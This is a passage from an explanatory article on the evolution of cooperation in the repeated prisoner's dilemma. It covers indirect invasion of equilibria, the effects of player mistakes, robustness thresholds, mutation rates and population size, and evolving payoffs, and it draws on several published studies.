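Nothing then reverses the invasion. Suspicious players earn 3.25 against the newcomers and defectors earn 2.31, so defectors decline relative to both other strategies until they disappear. The population settles at five sixths cooperate-tit-for-tat and one sixth suspicious tit-for-tat, with an average payoff of about 2.9. Ordinary tit-for-tat could also invade at 26 per cent, and it would replace both of the other strategies and return the population to where the first example began.

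A neutral mutant needs to spread less by chance on the way back than on the way out. In a population of 512, the descendants of a single neutral mutant have roughly a 1 in 133 chance of reaching 26 per cent of the population, compared with 1 in 285 for reaching five ninths. How often each route occurs also depends on how often mutation produces the strategies involved.

### A way out of every equilibrium

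García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that the problem in these two examples is general. If the game is likely enough to continue, and individual and collective interests conflict in each round, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The theorem covers all deterministic strategies, however long their memory, and finite mixtures of them. Infinitely many of these strategies are neutrally stable, but even they can be invaded indirectly in this way.

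An earlier working paper, *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), notes that such paths generally lead both to more cooperation and to less. It also raises the objection that, among infinitely many strategies, the paths might be too rare for any real population to find.

*No Strategy Can Win* describes simulations that address this objection. Each player's strategy is a finite automaton, a list of states, each with a move and a rule for which state comes next after each possible move by the opponent. A defector needs one state and tit-for-tat needs two, and the number of states has no upper limit. Mutation can add or delete a state, change a state's move, or change which state comes next. Any automaton can turn into any other through these steps, so nobody has to choose the competing strategies in advance.

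Everyone normally starts as a defector. In each generation, players meet in random pairs, play the game with the payoffs and continuation probability given above, and leave offspring in proportion to what they earn. One offspring in 10,000 mutates. With populations of 512 and of 1,024, the average payoff rose and fell repeatedly as cooperation and defection replaced each other. The larger population changed more smoothly.

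To find out why, García and van Veelen needed a rule for when a population had left an equilibrium, since a few mutants are nearly always present. They identified each population by the strategies that together made up at least 90 per cent of it, then checked whether the strategies that displaced an equilibrium had entered as neutral mutants. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the departures in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent at 1,000. They also used a separate program to calculate the best reply to each common strategy, and found that large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria. These populations therefore moved from one equilibrium to another instead of wandering at random.

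*No Strategy Can Win* concludes that greater intelligence cannot make cooperation stable, and that the way mutation explores the possible strategies matters more. The first claim follows from the theorem, and the second rests partly on García and Traulsen's finding that the pattern of mutation changes how much cooperation evolves. The working paper adds that averages can still be predicted despite the instability, because the kinds of invasions that occur make the population somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative over time.

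### Players who make mistakes

The proofs for pure strategies depend on histories that never occur. If players sometimes cooperate or defect by accident, every history sometimes occurs, so a mutant that responds differently to one of them no longer ties exactly with the residents.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable when players sometimes make mistakes. The strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that only mistakes can produce. Always defecting meets this condition, and so does a modified tit-for-tat.

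Ordinary tit-for-tat fails when players make mistakes. Suppose that one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. Its partner defects in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting. When the first player's turn to retaliate comes, it would average 2.29 from then on by retaliating, but 3 by cooperating. Under the usual modification, contrite tit-for-tat, a player who has defected by mistake accepts one round of retaliation and keeps cooperating.

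Cooperators can no longer drift into a population of contrite players. When a contrite player defects by mistake, a cooperator keeps cooperating and earns 3 in the next round, whereas another contrite player defects while its partner makes amends, and earns 4. If 1 per cent of moves are mistakes, the cooperator's average payoff is about 0.0075 lower. Mistakes put punishers at a disadvantage in the one-shot group game but favour them in the repeated game, because defecting in response to a mistake earns more than cooperating.

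Mistakes also prevent a population of defectors from returning to cooperation. If an opponent cooperates by accident, a suspicious player copies the move and earns 0 in the next round, when a defector would have earned 1. Defection and contrite tit-for-tat are therefore both stable, and which one a very large population keeps depends on the starting mix of strategies.

Lorberbaum and colleagues asked in 2002, in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, whether the earlier proofs rely on players who are "too perfect". They required the probability of cooperating to lie between e and 1 − e after every history, for some small e, in games of unlimited length. Among strategies that remember one round, they found exactly three ESSs:

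- Pavlov, another name for win-stay-lose-shift, which usually cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round.
- Grudge, which usually cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round.
- Defection, which usually defects whatever has happened.

Two of the three also depend on the payoffs. *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clemens 2013), an unpublished student paper, gives the conditions as 2R > T + P for Pavlov and R + 2S < 3P for Grudge. The first condition arises because a Pavlov player who has been exploited defects until its opponent also defects. An exploiter can at best alternate between T and P, which averages 2.5 in the example, less than the 3 that Pavlov players earn with each other.

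Grudge is stable only if it scores more against itself than a cooperator scores against it. Two Grudge players end up defecting and earning P, because any mistake stops their cooperation and only two simultaneous mistakes restore it. When a cooperator plays Grudge, a mistake by either player ends cooperation, but a single mistake by the Grudge player restores it. The pair therefore cooperates a third of the time, and the cooperator averages (R + 2S)/3. That is 1 here, the same as P, so Grudge just fails the condition. With the common alternative T = 5, Pavlov also just fails, leaving defection as the only stable strategy of the three.

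David Housman, who reviewed Clemens's draft, wrote that he was "fairly convinced" that the proof is wrong. The proof assumes that every strategy has a best reply with a one-round memory, and Housman gave a counterexample. His objection does not affect the simple argument that exploiting a Pavlov player does not benefit the exploiter.

How much mistakes help depends on how often each kind occurs. Graser and van Veelen (2024), in *Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with errors*, found that selection has little effect on behaviour after several mistakes, because such situations are rare. Strategies in their simulations often did not respond to these situations in the best way, although Boyd's condition requires it. If 1 per cent of moves are mistakes, a situation that needs two particular mistakes in a row arises about once in 10,000 rounds. A mutant that loses 1 each time it responds badly to that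 situation loses only 0.0001 per round on average, far too little to outweigh drift in a population of a thousand. Cooperation and forgiveness rose and then fell as Graser and van Veelen increased the error rate from zero.

Breaking ties in another way can favour only defectors. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) assumes that more complicated strategies slightly reduce their users' payoffs. No strategy is simpler than defection, so suspicious tit-for-tat can't drift into a population of defectors, and any small enough group of mutants there dies out. But in a population of tit-for-tat players, a cooperator's strategy is simpler and now earns more, so it spreads by selection. None of the more cooperative equilibria resists indirect invasion.

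### How large a share a strategy needs

Although no strategy is stable, some equilibria are less fragile than others. Bendor and Swistak compared strategies by the share of the population each needs to keep selection from reducing it further, whatever strategies invade. They found that cooperative strategies that retaliate need the smallest share, and that less efficient strategies need larger shares.

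In the example, where the game lasts four rounds on average, tit-for-tat gains on defectors when it makes up more than one sixth of the population, and defectors gain on tit-for-tat when they make up more than five sixths. If the game lasts 20 rounds on average, the thresholds are 2.6 per cent for tit-for-tat and 97.4 per cent for defectors.

Tit-for-tat can face stronger opponents than defectors, such as invaders who recognize each other, cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. In a very long game, a tit-for-tat player and its opponent earn almost the same amount per round from each other. Call this amount v, which cannot exceed 3. If p is the share of tit-for-tat players, they average 3p + v(1 − p), while the invaders average at most vp + 3(1 − p). The difference is (3 − v)(2p − 1), so tit-for-tat does at least as well as any mixture of invaders once it makes up half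 of the population. No share of the population protects defectors in this way in a very long game, because invaders who cooperate only with each other earn more than defectors even when the invaders are very rare.

This advantage applies only to selection, so drift can still push tit-for-tat's share below one half. Tit-for-tat can then recover from a smaller share than defectors could, which helps explain why reciprocal strategies keep coming back in simulations.

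### Larger populations and more mutation

In simulations with a mutation rate of one in 10,000, new mutants are so rare that a neutral mutant can drift for a long time without meeting a strategy that would exploit it. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that higher mutation rates help cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extends the test from populations of 100 or 200 to populations as large as 100,000.

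Players in Nowak's model remember one or two rounds, play games of unlimited length and make occasional mistakes. Each player chooses a random partner, and then either adopts a random new strategy, with probability μ, or compares its payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. Mutant strategies often have probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1, because the most successful strategies do.

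When helping costs nearly as much as it benefits the other player (95 per cent, for instance), the population switches between cooperation and defection. Nowak found that cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards being too lenient, as in the tit-for-tat example. How long each phase lasts depends on the mutation rate. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the results were:

| Mutation rate μ | Where the population spends its time |
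|---|---|
| below 0.01% | more in defection than in cooperation |
| 0.5% to 5% | almost all in cooperation |
| above 5% | almost all in between |

Periods of defection end when a strategy like tit-for-tat appears, so more mutation shortens them. In large populations, more mutation also lengthens periods of cooperation, or at least doesn't shorten them until the rate gets too high. Nowak attributes this to mutation maintaining a variety of strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. In a population of 100, more mutation shortens the cooperative periods.

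Population size seems to matter because random drift can upset the balance at one third cooperators, and drift weakens as the population N grows. The forces that maintain the balance are proportional to the mutation rate μ, because mutation supplies both the defectors who hold cooperators back and the new tit-for-tat players. The balance can therefore last only if Nμ, the number of mutants per generation, is well above 1. Nμ was between 0.05 and 0.1 in the simulations in *No Strategy Can Win*, and 10 in Nowak's runs with 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 per cent.

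With those settings, players who remembered two rounds reached the highest possible average payoff in all 289 games that Nowak tested, including games in which taking turns yields a higher payoff than constant cooperation. This result doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern a single strategy or a fixed mixture without further mutation. Individual strategies still come and go in Nowak's populations, but the level of cooperation stays high.

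### When the payoffs evolve too

All of these results are for fixed payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let the payoffs change along with the strategies. Players remember only the previous round. Cooperating costs a player C and gives the other player B, with B = 3 and C = 1 at the start. Once a population of 100 has settled down, mutations can change B by up to 0.1 in either direction, and C changes with it so that each extra unit of cost brings 1.25 extra units of benefit.

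Cooperation was common at first and then collapsed. Players who cooperate with each other gain from a larger B − C, so selection favoured higher benefits and higher costs. As both rose, the ratio of benefit to cost fell, and this ratio determines how well cooperative strategies resist defection. Stewart and Plotkin derived exact conditions for a strategy to be robust against all mutants. The next table shows how these conditions apply, as B and C rise together, to strategies that fully cooperate with their own kind and to those that always defect with their own kind.

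| Cost C | Benefit B | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Cooperative strategies that are robust | Defecting strategies that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 26% | 27% |
| 20 | 26.75 | 6.75 | 14% | 34% |

Defection became dominant even as the payoff for mutual cooperation kept rising, and the population's average payoff often fell. Cooperation also collapsed when selection was weak, when changes in strategy were small, and when payoffs mutated less often than strategies.

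This result depends on costs and benefits rising together in this way. If mutations raised the benefit but left the cost unchanged, cooperation remained stable. If costs rose faster than benefits, cooperative strategies became more common, even though cooperating brought smaller rewards. Stewart and Plotkin think the trade-off they studied is widespread. Their examples are people who adjust how often and how severely they punish free riders, and marine bacteria that share the molecules they use to collect iron.

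In a further version, mutations could let an exploited cooperator recover part of the benefit it had given away. Cooperation first collapsed into defection, as before. The few remaining cooperators then evolved to recover more and more, until cooperating with a defector gave a higher payoff than defecting in return. At that point the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and strategies that alternate between cooperating and defecting took over the population.
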